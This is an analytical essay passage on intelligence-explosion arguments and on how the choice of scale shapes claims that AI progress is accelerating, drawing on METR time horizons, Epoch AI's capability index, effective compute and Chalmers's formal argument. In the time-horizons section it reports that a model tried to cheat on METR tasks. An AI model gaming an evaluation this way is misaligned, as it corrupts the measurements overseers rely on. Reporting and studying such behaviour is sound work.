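Hutter gives a more extreme example from chess. In it, perfect play has an intelligence of 1, and the best program at time *t* has an intelligence of *t*. The program reaches the top of this scale at time 1 without an explosion. But if we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*), the same program scores 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and its score goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1.

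Hutter calls this a mathematical singularity but doubts that a real intelligence explosion would accompany it. He finds the original scale more plausible because a program at *t* + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at *t*.

This intuition is weaker than it looks. Suppose that *I* is the share of moves on which the program finds a best move. Then 1/(1 − *I*) is the average number of moves up to and including its first mistake, which is also sensible to measure. A program that improves from 0.99 to 0.999 raises its chance of a faultless 40-move game from 67% to 96%. The same improvement of 0.009 starting from 0.5 leaves that chance practically zero. An infinite score on the second scale means that the program never makes a mistake. Hutter is right that this would not be an explosion, but the reason is that perfect chess is a limited achievement on either scale.

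Chalmers noticed that the same problem affects Good's argument. If the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose a person scores 100, each generation of machines scores 10% more than the last, and superintelligence means 100 times the human score. The machines reach superintelligence in 49 generations. On a scale of base-10 logarithms, the person scores 2, and the gains shrink from about 2% in the first generation to about 1% in the forty-ninth. Superintelligence now requires a score of 200, which the machines would take nearly 4,800 generations to reach.

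Chalmers replies that the argument should use only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive idea of intelligence. That rules out absurd scales, but we may not be able to choose between a score and its logarithm by intuition.

### What rescaling can't change

Rescaling keeps the order of the machines and the dates on which they appear, so it can't change whether a series of machines ever overtakes a particular machine. In an earlier example, successive machines scored 100, 110, 115 and 117.5, with each gain half the previous one. Rescaling could make every gain equal, and the diminishing returns would disappear. But if a machine with an original score of 120 is possible, the series never reaches it on any scale.

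Whether a measure of intelligence reaches infinity can depend on its scale. Taking logarithms does not change the date on which a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit if the quantity does. Rescaling to *I*/(1 + *I*) removes the infinity, because 9 becomes 0.9, 99 becomes 0.99 and infinity becomes 1.

Rescaling also can't make exponential growth reach infinity at a finite date if every possible machine has a finite score, because whatever machine exists on that date will have one of those scores. Hutter's chess scale produces an infinity only because it gives an infinite score to a perfect player, and such a player is possible in theory.

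A sudden change of pace is also robust to rescaling. If progress doubles in speed overnight, the machines just before and just after the change are at nearly the same point on the scale, so a smooth rescaling multiplies both speeds by the same factor and the speed still doubles. A gradual change is less robust because measuring it means comparing progress at different points on the scale, and a rescaling may stretch the scale at one point and compress it at another.

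"Twice as fast" can also be defined without a scale of intelligence. If a laboratory takes one year to get from one machine to a better one with AI's help, and would have taken two years without it, then AI has doubled the speed of that research, however we score the two machines. But nobody can observe how long the laboratory would have taken without AI.

### Ways to justify a scale

One way to justify a scale is by intuition, as Chalmers does. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, suggest that researchers who have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 could use the difference between them as a unit. But intuition is least reliable above the human level, and they acknowledge that nobody knows what a machine two such jumps ahead of today's could do.

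Another way is to choose a scale that predicts something, as differences in chess ratings predict the results of games. But two scales can make the same predictions and show different kinds of growth. We could replace each player's rating with 10 to the power of the rating divided by 400, and predict results from the ratio of two players' scores instead of the difference. The predictions would be identical, but a program that gains 40 rating points a year improves linearly on the first scale and exponentially, by 26% a year, on the second.

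A third way is to measure effects in the world. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, uses the revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini. Annual growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, and to an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 that Todd covers. These multiples are meaningful because revenue has a true zero.

But as Todd explains, OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share increases. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. Revenue can also rise because a company finds more customers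 for the same model.

### Effective compute

*Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the computation, each chip counts as three. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly factors:

- 1.5 for more computing power per dollar
- 2.5 for higher spending
- 3 for better algorithms

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 as a conservative estimate. Ten years at this rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

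Computation has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that effective compute grows tenfold a year. It would be accelerating if the yearly factor rose above ten. The least certain part of that factor is the contribution from algorithms, because it depends on which result the old and new methods have to match. Ho and colleagues put this contribution at about 6 instead of 3, with estimates from 1 to 50 depending on the family of models they used. Using 6 would raise the yearly factor for effective compute to 22.5. A reported acceleration might therefore come from a change in how someone measured algorithmic progress.

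Effective compute also measures what goes into AI, and we can infer little from it about the resulting capabilities. Genewein and colleagues think that if effective compute grows exponentially, capabilities could grow linearly, exponentially or at any rate in between. Growth would be linear if equal gains in capability took exponentially increasing amounts of effective compute, and exponential if capabilities were proportional to effective compute.

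### Capability indices

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so no single one can track progress for long. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other models' results link their tests. For example, if model A beats model B on an easy test and model C beats A on a hard one, C is probably better than B.

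Ho and colleagues set out the method, which resembles item response theory but uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions. If a model has capability *C*, and a benchmark has difficulty *D* and slope α, the predicted score is

1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−α(C−D)</sup>).

With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. In this study, a computer found the values that best fit 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

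The index is at best an interval scale, because its zero and the size of its unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set both using WinoGrande, a test of common sense, and on the resulting scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI's public index uses different units, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the public scale and at least 34% higher on the original one, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

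The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year, in nearly a straight line, but this doesn't show that AI's intelligence grows linearly. As with chess ratings, we could report *e*<sup>C</sup> instead of *C* and make the same predictions, and progress would then be exponential, at 73% a year. Ho and colleagues also found that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, by about 0.39 units for each tenfold increase. Exponential growth in effective compute therefore appears as linear growth in the index.

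A change in the slope is more informative. Ho and colleagues' method detected an acceleration in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, or 1.95 times as fast. A sudden change like this would remain under any smooth rescaling. But it may not be real, because the method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

The results do not seem to depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* repeated two of its main comparisons on two other capability scales, and neither changed direction. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch AI's index with one based on a different set of benchmarks. The two indexes had a correlation of 0.95, and the best models improved at similar rates on both, by 1.16 and 1.24 standard deviations a year from March 2024 to October 2026.

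But different benchmarks can all omit the same things. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both on Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

### Is Anthropic's progress twice as fast?

The scale matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's own work is plausibly the cause. Nobody can tell whether capabilities are improving twice as fast without a scale on which differences have meaning.

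METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, found in autumn 2026 that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR reached a broader conclusion: capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own research is probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

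The estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published data points also fit more than one explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matches the data quite well.

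The comparison also depends on the scale, because the newer models are higher up it than the older ones. If a point near the top represents 20% less progress than a point further down, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. A point near the top could equally represent more progress, in which case the acceleration would be greater. It is therefore much safer to say that progress became somewhat faster than to say that it became twice as fast, but whether the policy's threshold is met depends on the difference.

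### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure uses human working time as its unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, which its researchers have applied mainly to software tasks:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate instead.
2. A model attempts each task six times.
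3. A fitted curve shows how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people.
4. The model's *time horizon* is the length at which that chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes them much faster. A thousand separate one-hour problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

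GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's, in August 2025, was 2 hours 17 minutes. In December, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, discusses this estimate. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

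Minutes have a true zero, so one time horizon can be twice as long as another, but a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as able. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

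The doubling time has fallen. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal's figure for November 2026 is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, these figures understate the acceleration, because each doubling since early 2025 has been a bigger step in difficulty than the doublings between GPT-4 and early 2025.

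Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect it. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error grows with task length, for instance if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people.

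The measurements are least reliable for long tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and by the spring it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. In June, METR's (2026) estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model had tried to cheat. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 if it discarded them and over 270 if it counted them as successes.

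METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), growth was still exponential on some tasks, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

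The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index with those OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work, all at 80% success. The index-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The gap would only delay the trend if the internal horizons grew at the same rate.

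### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures published in April 2025, included a curve on which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. One argument for such a curve is that the longer the tasks someone can already do, the fewer new skills they need for even longer ones. A person who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year one, but someone who can concentrate for only a minute may need to learn a lot to finish an hour's work. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches infinity after 60 months.

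An infinite horizon only requires the machine to succeed at least half the time, however long the task is. A machine of ordinary ability might manage this if it reliably detected and corrected its own mistakes. The infinity is like the one in Hutter's chess example.

The scenario's curve soon seemed too steep. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted METR's figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. The model's time horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. Another forum user, β-redex, replied that this was strong evidence against the curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. METR had also found that exponential growth fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much better than hyperbolic growth did.

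Doubling times have since shortened, as the scenario predicted. But a single switch to a faster exponential would also shorten them, and the two are hard to tell apart with only a few years of noisy data. Naam's comparison suggests that the scenario's horizons are about three times as long as those estimated from Epoch AI's index. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that puts AI about six months behind the scenario. Yet Mowshowitz considers the twofold acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of it. Both can be right, because Naam compares the length of tasks and Mowshowitz compares the speed of research.

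### Returns to software research

Researchers at Forethought, an institute in Oxford, have modelled whether AI could cause an explosion by improving software alone, with no new chips. The most important quantity in their models is the return to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient.

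Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research proceeds twice as fast. In the growth equation, software efficiency then has an exponent *p* of 2 − 1/*r*. Growth is hyperbolic if *r* is above 1. For example, if *r* is 2, *p* is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 70% as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is one half, *p* is 0 and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

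This threshold doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence. Reporting the square of software efficiency would double the apparent value of *r*. But the number of AI researchers that the chips can run would then depend on the square root of the new score, so the threshold value of *r* would also double, and reaching it would take the same software progress as before. Software efficiency has a true zero, and the model links it to a quantity we can count.

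Past data don't clearly show whether *r* is above 1. If software efficiency triples in a year while accumulated research doubles, *r* is about 1.6. If both triple, *r* is 1. Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is that efficiency grows by a factor of 6 a year, which makes *r* about 2.6 if accumulated research doubles. Under the same assumption, their full range of 1 to 50 gives values of *r* from 0 to about 5.6.

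The model also assumes that research needs only researchers. AI researchers run experiments on chips, and if the number of chips is fixed, a million more researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips. *r* will also fall as software approaches the best possible. Hutter considered an intelligence explosion with fixed computing power implausible even if algorithms improved. According to Mowshowitz, METR has so far found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. But Anthropic has been getting more chips as well as better software.

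### Limits and S-shaped curves

Neither exponential nor hyperbolic growth can continue forever in a finite world. Hutter describes two ways to get more computing power. People or machines can make better computers from the same matter, or they can turn more matter into computers. The first stops working when computers are as efficient as physics allows, and the second when no more matter is within reach. Even exponential growth could reach a distant limit quickly. If physics allowed effective compute to increase by another factor of 10<sup>20</sup>, growth of tenfold a year would reach that limit in 20 years.

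Genewein and colleagues expect the growth rate in any natural system to fall long before it reaches a singularity, which gives an S-shaped curve. The simplest such curve is

dI/dt = k × I × (1 − I/M),

where *M* is the ceiling. When *I* is small, the last factor is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As *I* gets close to *M*, growth stops.

The early part of the curve gives almost no information about how high the ceiling is. Suppose *I* starts at 1 and at first doubles about once a year. After five years it is 31 if the ceiling is 1,000, and 32 if the ceiling is a million. METR declines to fit an S-shaped curve to its time horizons because small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

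A curve of benchmark scores can also flatten because scores can't exceed 100%, even if the models keep improving at the same pace. Epoch AI's index combines many such curves into one nearly straight line. A shortage of chips or electricity, by contrast, delays the next machine by the same number of months whichever scale is used.

The limit on growth may also be so high that it makes little difference to us. Hutter thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a singularity in the strict sense, but he points out that today's computers are extremely far from the physical limits. If machines turned the whole Earth into the best possible computer, growth would follow an S-shaped curve and level off, but no one would remain outside the computer to observe this.

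## The explosion argument without a measure of intelligence

The software models need no scale of intelligence because they use the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that these models therefore describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. Good claimed that machines would become more intelligent, not just more efficient. Chalmers defends that claim first by assuming that every system has an intelligence value, and then by replacing intelligence with specific skills, such as programming.

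### Chalmers's argument step by step

The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human before long.
2. If there is such AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The time limits matter because slower processes might also lead to superintelligence eventually, as Hanson objected. For example, IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this adds only 90 points in 300 years.

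Each premise also has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they limit the ability itself. If every possible obstacle counted as a defeater, the argument would show only that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it. Chalmers thinks that if an explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that people or machines don't want one.

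Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, which engineers could eventually copy. Another argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in the evolution argument. Even if intelligent life is an extraordinarily rare accident, we would still find ourselves on a planet where it had happened. Today's models have made the premise much easier to accept than in 2010.

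The second premise depends on how people create the first human-level AI. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but being better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Similarly, a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. With machine learning, by contrast, developers can produce a more intelligent system by improving the learning method or training for longer. Chalmers calls methods that can be improved in this way *extendible*.

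Good's reasoning comes in at the third premise. Let AI<sub>1</sub> be the first AI+, let AI<sub>0</sub> be its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine must exceed its own creator by at least δ. Chalmers then argues as follows:

- If there is AI+, there is an AI<sub>1</sub>. This is true by definition.
- Whenever there is an AI<sub>n</sub>, it will create an AI<sub>n+1</sub>, absent defeaters.
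- If the series continues without end, it eventually reaches AI++.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink so quickly that the series approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that the definition of δ excludes this, since every gain has to be at least δ. That is correct, but it leaves open whether each machine can create a successor that much better than itself.

### The proportionality thesis

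Chalmers supports the explosion argument with the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that increases in intelligence bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its creator can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than the best one its creator could design.

To make "proportionate" precise, Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100. The table compares three series that start at 1. In the first, every gain is 10%. In the second, each gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on). In the third, each gain is a twentieth smaller than the one before (10%, 9.5%, 9.03% and so on).

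| Generation | Constant gains | Gains that halve | Gains that shrink by a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 2.16 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 5.99 |
| Limit | none | 1.21 | 7.04 |

Constant gains pass 100 in the 49th generation. Gains that halve level off about 21% above the start, so the machines would remain close to the first AI+. The last column is more surprising, because gains that shrink only slightly in each generation still level off at about seven times the starting level. After ten generations, this series would still look much like the one that reaches 100.

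Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. That is a much weaker claim than saying it holds for every possible machine for ever, though 49 generations without any loss is still a strong assumption.

The number of generations also doesn't determine how long they take. If each took six months, 49 would take more than 24 years. Chalmers expects the steps to be quick because the machines will run on much faster hardware than a brain. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time* and treats it as a neglected factor. Capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, however large the gain in each generation.

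### Is the thesis true?

Chalmers supports the thesis mainly with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small but led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It can't show that returns will stay high through dozens of generations. In a 1960 model, the world's population grew hyperbolically and became infinite by 2026. The model fitted past data, but population growth then slowed.

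Thorstad also argues that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but designed no computers. If Chalmers means only skill at design, it isn't clear that Turing's lead was small, or that the machines Turing designed could design anything. These objections greatly weaken the Turing example, though the thesis could still be true.

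A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody of the argument. A "superteacher", who surpasses all existing teachers, could train even better teachers, so there would be a teaching explosion, which few people expect. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and every pupil has a human brain with a limited capacity. Machine designers don't have to work with the same brain each time, so their limit may be much higher. But the parody shows that "better X can make better X" isn't enough for an explosion.

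Thorstad argues more generally that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject rather than the researchers.

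The figures for chips can also support the argument for an explosion. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling throughout that period because companies greatly increased their research. So progress can stay exponential while ideas get harder to find, if research effort grows fast enough. In an explosion, the machines would supply the extra effort.

Whether they could supply enough depends partly on how useful copies are. The forum post *rebooting the singularity*, a reply to sceptics such as Thorstad, imagines copying a talented researcher called Ava. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain, whereas a company that kept hiring people would have to accept increasingly weak candidates. A critic in the discussion replied that a company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots. Both points seem right, so each of the first few copies is probably worth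 more than the thousandth.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but it is hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, and invites opponents to name measures that improve exponentially.

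METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months, so at least one measure now shows exponential growth. But both the objection that no measure does and this reply to it are weak, because rescaling a score can turn linear growth into exponential growth. The shape of the curve therefore can't settle whether intelligence grows in proportion to anything.

### Returns on cognitive investment

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* turns the proportionality thesis into the question of how much additional thinking a machine can do if it invests its thinking in getting more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms.

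Yudkowsky illustrates the importance of the answer with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that physicists built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies away if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. In the Chicago pile *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the physicists shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

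The reaction in the Chicago pile grew slowly because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms release after a delay. With the same *k* from immediate neutrons alone, the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. A machine that has to wait for a new chip factory is likewise slowed by a delay, while one that improves by rewriting its own software can use each improvement to make the next much sooner.

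Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI:

- In a *fizzle*, *k* is below 1. Returns might grow only with the logarithm of the work, for example. A thousand units of work would then buy 3 units of improvement, and reinvesting those would raise the return only to 3.0013.
- In a *combustion*, *k* is slightly above 1. AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, which might come to double every few months.
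- In an *explosion*, *k* is well above 1 and the gains come back quickly. One machine could then improve far beyond its rivals.

Physicists can count neutrons, but *k* has no such clear meaning for intelligence. Suppose machines score 100, 110, 121 and 133.1. The gains in points are 10, 11 and 12.1, each 1.1 times the last, so *k* is 1.1. The same gains in percentages are all 10%, so *k* is exactly 1. Yudkowsky uses the pile only as an illustration, and admits that nobody understands minds as well as those physicists understood uranium.

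His evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so later improvements to the brain don't seem to have been exponentially harder. People have never been able to reinvest the benefits of farming, science or computers in larger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could, so we might underestimate what such reinvestment can do if we judge by human history.

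The second point is stronger than the first. Evolutionary time is measurable, but we don't know how much intelligence each step added. The step to *Homo sapiens* may also have included a gain that can't be repeated. *New report*, Yudkowsky's summary of the work, lists among its topics how much of our lead over chimpanzees comes from individual intelligence and how much from a one-time gain in our ability to accumulate knowledge. If most of the lead comes from accumulated knowledge, we can learn little from evolution about the returns on further intelligence.

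In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson offers a historical counterexample. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But the team didn't become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that effective tools need thousands of small insights, usually from a large community.

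Yudkowsky answers by emphasising how quickly the output of a process becomes an input to it. Engelbart's tools helped the designers but didn't change their brains. If machines do the designing, a better machine is also a better designer. This difference is important, but thousands of small insights are still needed. A large population of machines might find them all, as a large community of people does.

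### Replacing intelligence with G and H

Someone who doubts that intelligence is one thing, or that anyone can measure it, may still accept that some people and machines are better programmers than others. Chalmers therefore restates the argument with two capacities. *G* is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and is unrelated to the psychologists' *g*. *H* is a capacity we care about, such as skill at science. If *G* explodes and *H* depends on it in the right way, *H* will rise too.

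The formal version needs these definitions:

- A *parameter* gives each system a positive number. It measures a capacity if a system with more of the capacity always gets a higher number.
- *G′*(*x*) is the highest value of *G* that system *x* can give to a machine it creates. If *x* can build machines with a *G* of up to 110, then *G′*(*x*) is 110.
- *G* *strictly tracks* *H* if a higher *G* always brings at least a proportionate increase in *H*. In symbols, whenever *G*(*a*) > *G*(*b*), *H*(*a*)/*H*(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).
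- *G* *loosely tracks* *H* if a high enough *G* guarantees as much *H* as we like. In symbols, for every *y* there is an *x* such that any system with *G* > *x* has *H* > *y*.
- *G* is *self-amplifying* for us if we can create a system with more *G* than we have, and *G* strictly tracks *G′* along the chain that starts with us.

There are two premises: *G* is self-amplifying for us, and *G* loosely tracks *H*. The conclusion follows in a few steps:

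1. We can build a machine, AI<sub>1</sub>, whose *G* is the highest we can achieve. Let δ be *G*(AI<sub>1</sub>) divided by our own *G*. It is greater than 1.
2. AI<sub>1</sub> has δ times as much *G* as we have. By strict tracking, *G′*(AI<sub>1</sub>) is at least δ times *our* *G′*.
3. Our *G′* is *G*(AI<sub>1</sub>), so AI<sub>1</sub> can build an AI<sub>2</sub> with at least δ × *G*(AI<sub>1</sub>).
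4. The same reasoning applies to AI<sub>2</sub> and every later machine. After *n* generations, *G* is at least δ<sup>n</sup> times our own, and this passes any number we choose.
5. By loose tracking, *H* also passes any number we choose.

If δ is 1.1 and a hundredfold increase in *H* takes a thousandfold increase in *G*, the machines need 73 generations.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubt has to be about the premises. Strict tracking between *G* and *G′* is the proportionality thesis with *G* in place of intelligence, so Thorstad's objections to the thesis also apply to programming skill.

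### Does G need a scale?

Strict tracking depends on ratios, so it isn't enough to know which of two programmers is better. If *G* rises by 10% each generation, its logarithm rises by a smaller percentage each generation than the last, so strict tracking fails on the logarithmic scale even though the machines are the same.

The machines still pass every level on the new scale, so this matters less than it seems to. Strict tracking is sufficient for that result but not necessary. The essential claim is that the chain eventually overtakes any machine we could name, and this requires only an ordering of machines.

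If a chain of machines really does get stuck, choosing a convenient scale doesn't change that. Take the earlier series of machines that scored 100, 110, 115 and 117.5 and never reached 120. If we replace each score *s* with 1/(120 − *s*), the scores become 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. They double every time, so strict tracking holds. But if a better machine with an original score of 120 is possible, any scale that Chalmers allows must give it a finite score higher than all the others. The new scores grow without limit, so no finite score is high enough, and the new scale isn't allowed. If no better machine is possible, the endless doubling means only that the chain is getting closer to the limit of what is possible.

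Saying how soon the explosion comes or how far it goes still requires a scale. One option is to choose a *G* with a natural unit, such as the number of programming jobs of a fixed kind that a machine completes in a day. But proportionality is then a claim about that unit, and doubling the number of routine jobs a machine completes might not double the number its best successor can complete.

### What would explode?

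Hutter remarks that Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a definition of intelligence, and mostly agrees with the result, but objects that we still don't learn from it what a society of ultra-intelligent beings would be like. If we know only that some *G* and some *H* will explode, we don't know whether to expect better medicines or better weapons. We can get a prediction from the argument only when someone names the capacities that *G* and *H* stand for.

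Hanson objects more fundamentally to treating intelligence as a single quantity. He compares an intelligence explosion to a "betterness explosion", in which people who study betterness get better at everything, including getting better. The idea sounds absurd because a better cup of tea and a better car have no common ingredient that anyone could increase. Hanson thinks intelligence may likewise be little more than a name for being good at many mental tasks. A general theory of intelligence might exist, but it would be unlikely to give us much power to improve intelligence.

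But betterness is an extreme comparison. The blog post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* compares intelligence with physical strength. Strength also covers many abilities, since arms and legs have different muscles. But people with strong arms tend to have strong legs, and steroids make all the muscles grow, so we can increase strength even though it isn't a single thing inside the body. More computing power and data may similarly improve many of a machine's abilities at once.

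Chalmers's second version requires even less unity, because its *G* can be one fairly narrow skill, such as programming. Hanson's point still applies on a smaller scale, though, because programming itself consists of many skills. A machine might write code ten times as fast but be no better at deciding what to write, so its successor may be no better than one that people would have designed.

### Which skills have to improve?

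In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) observes that an intelligence explosion requires only the skills involved in improving intelligence, which agrees with Good's 1959 argument. Benthall uses this point to argue against an explosion, because a few specific skills may be very hard to improve.

Bostrom models the rate at which intelligence grows as the effort put into improvement divided by *recalcitrance*, or resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance may rise as well. If it also rises in proportion to intelligence, a machine that is twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort against twice the resistance, so its intelligence grows only linearly.

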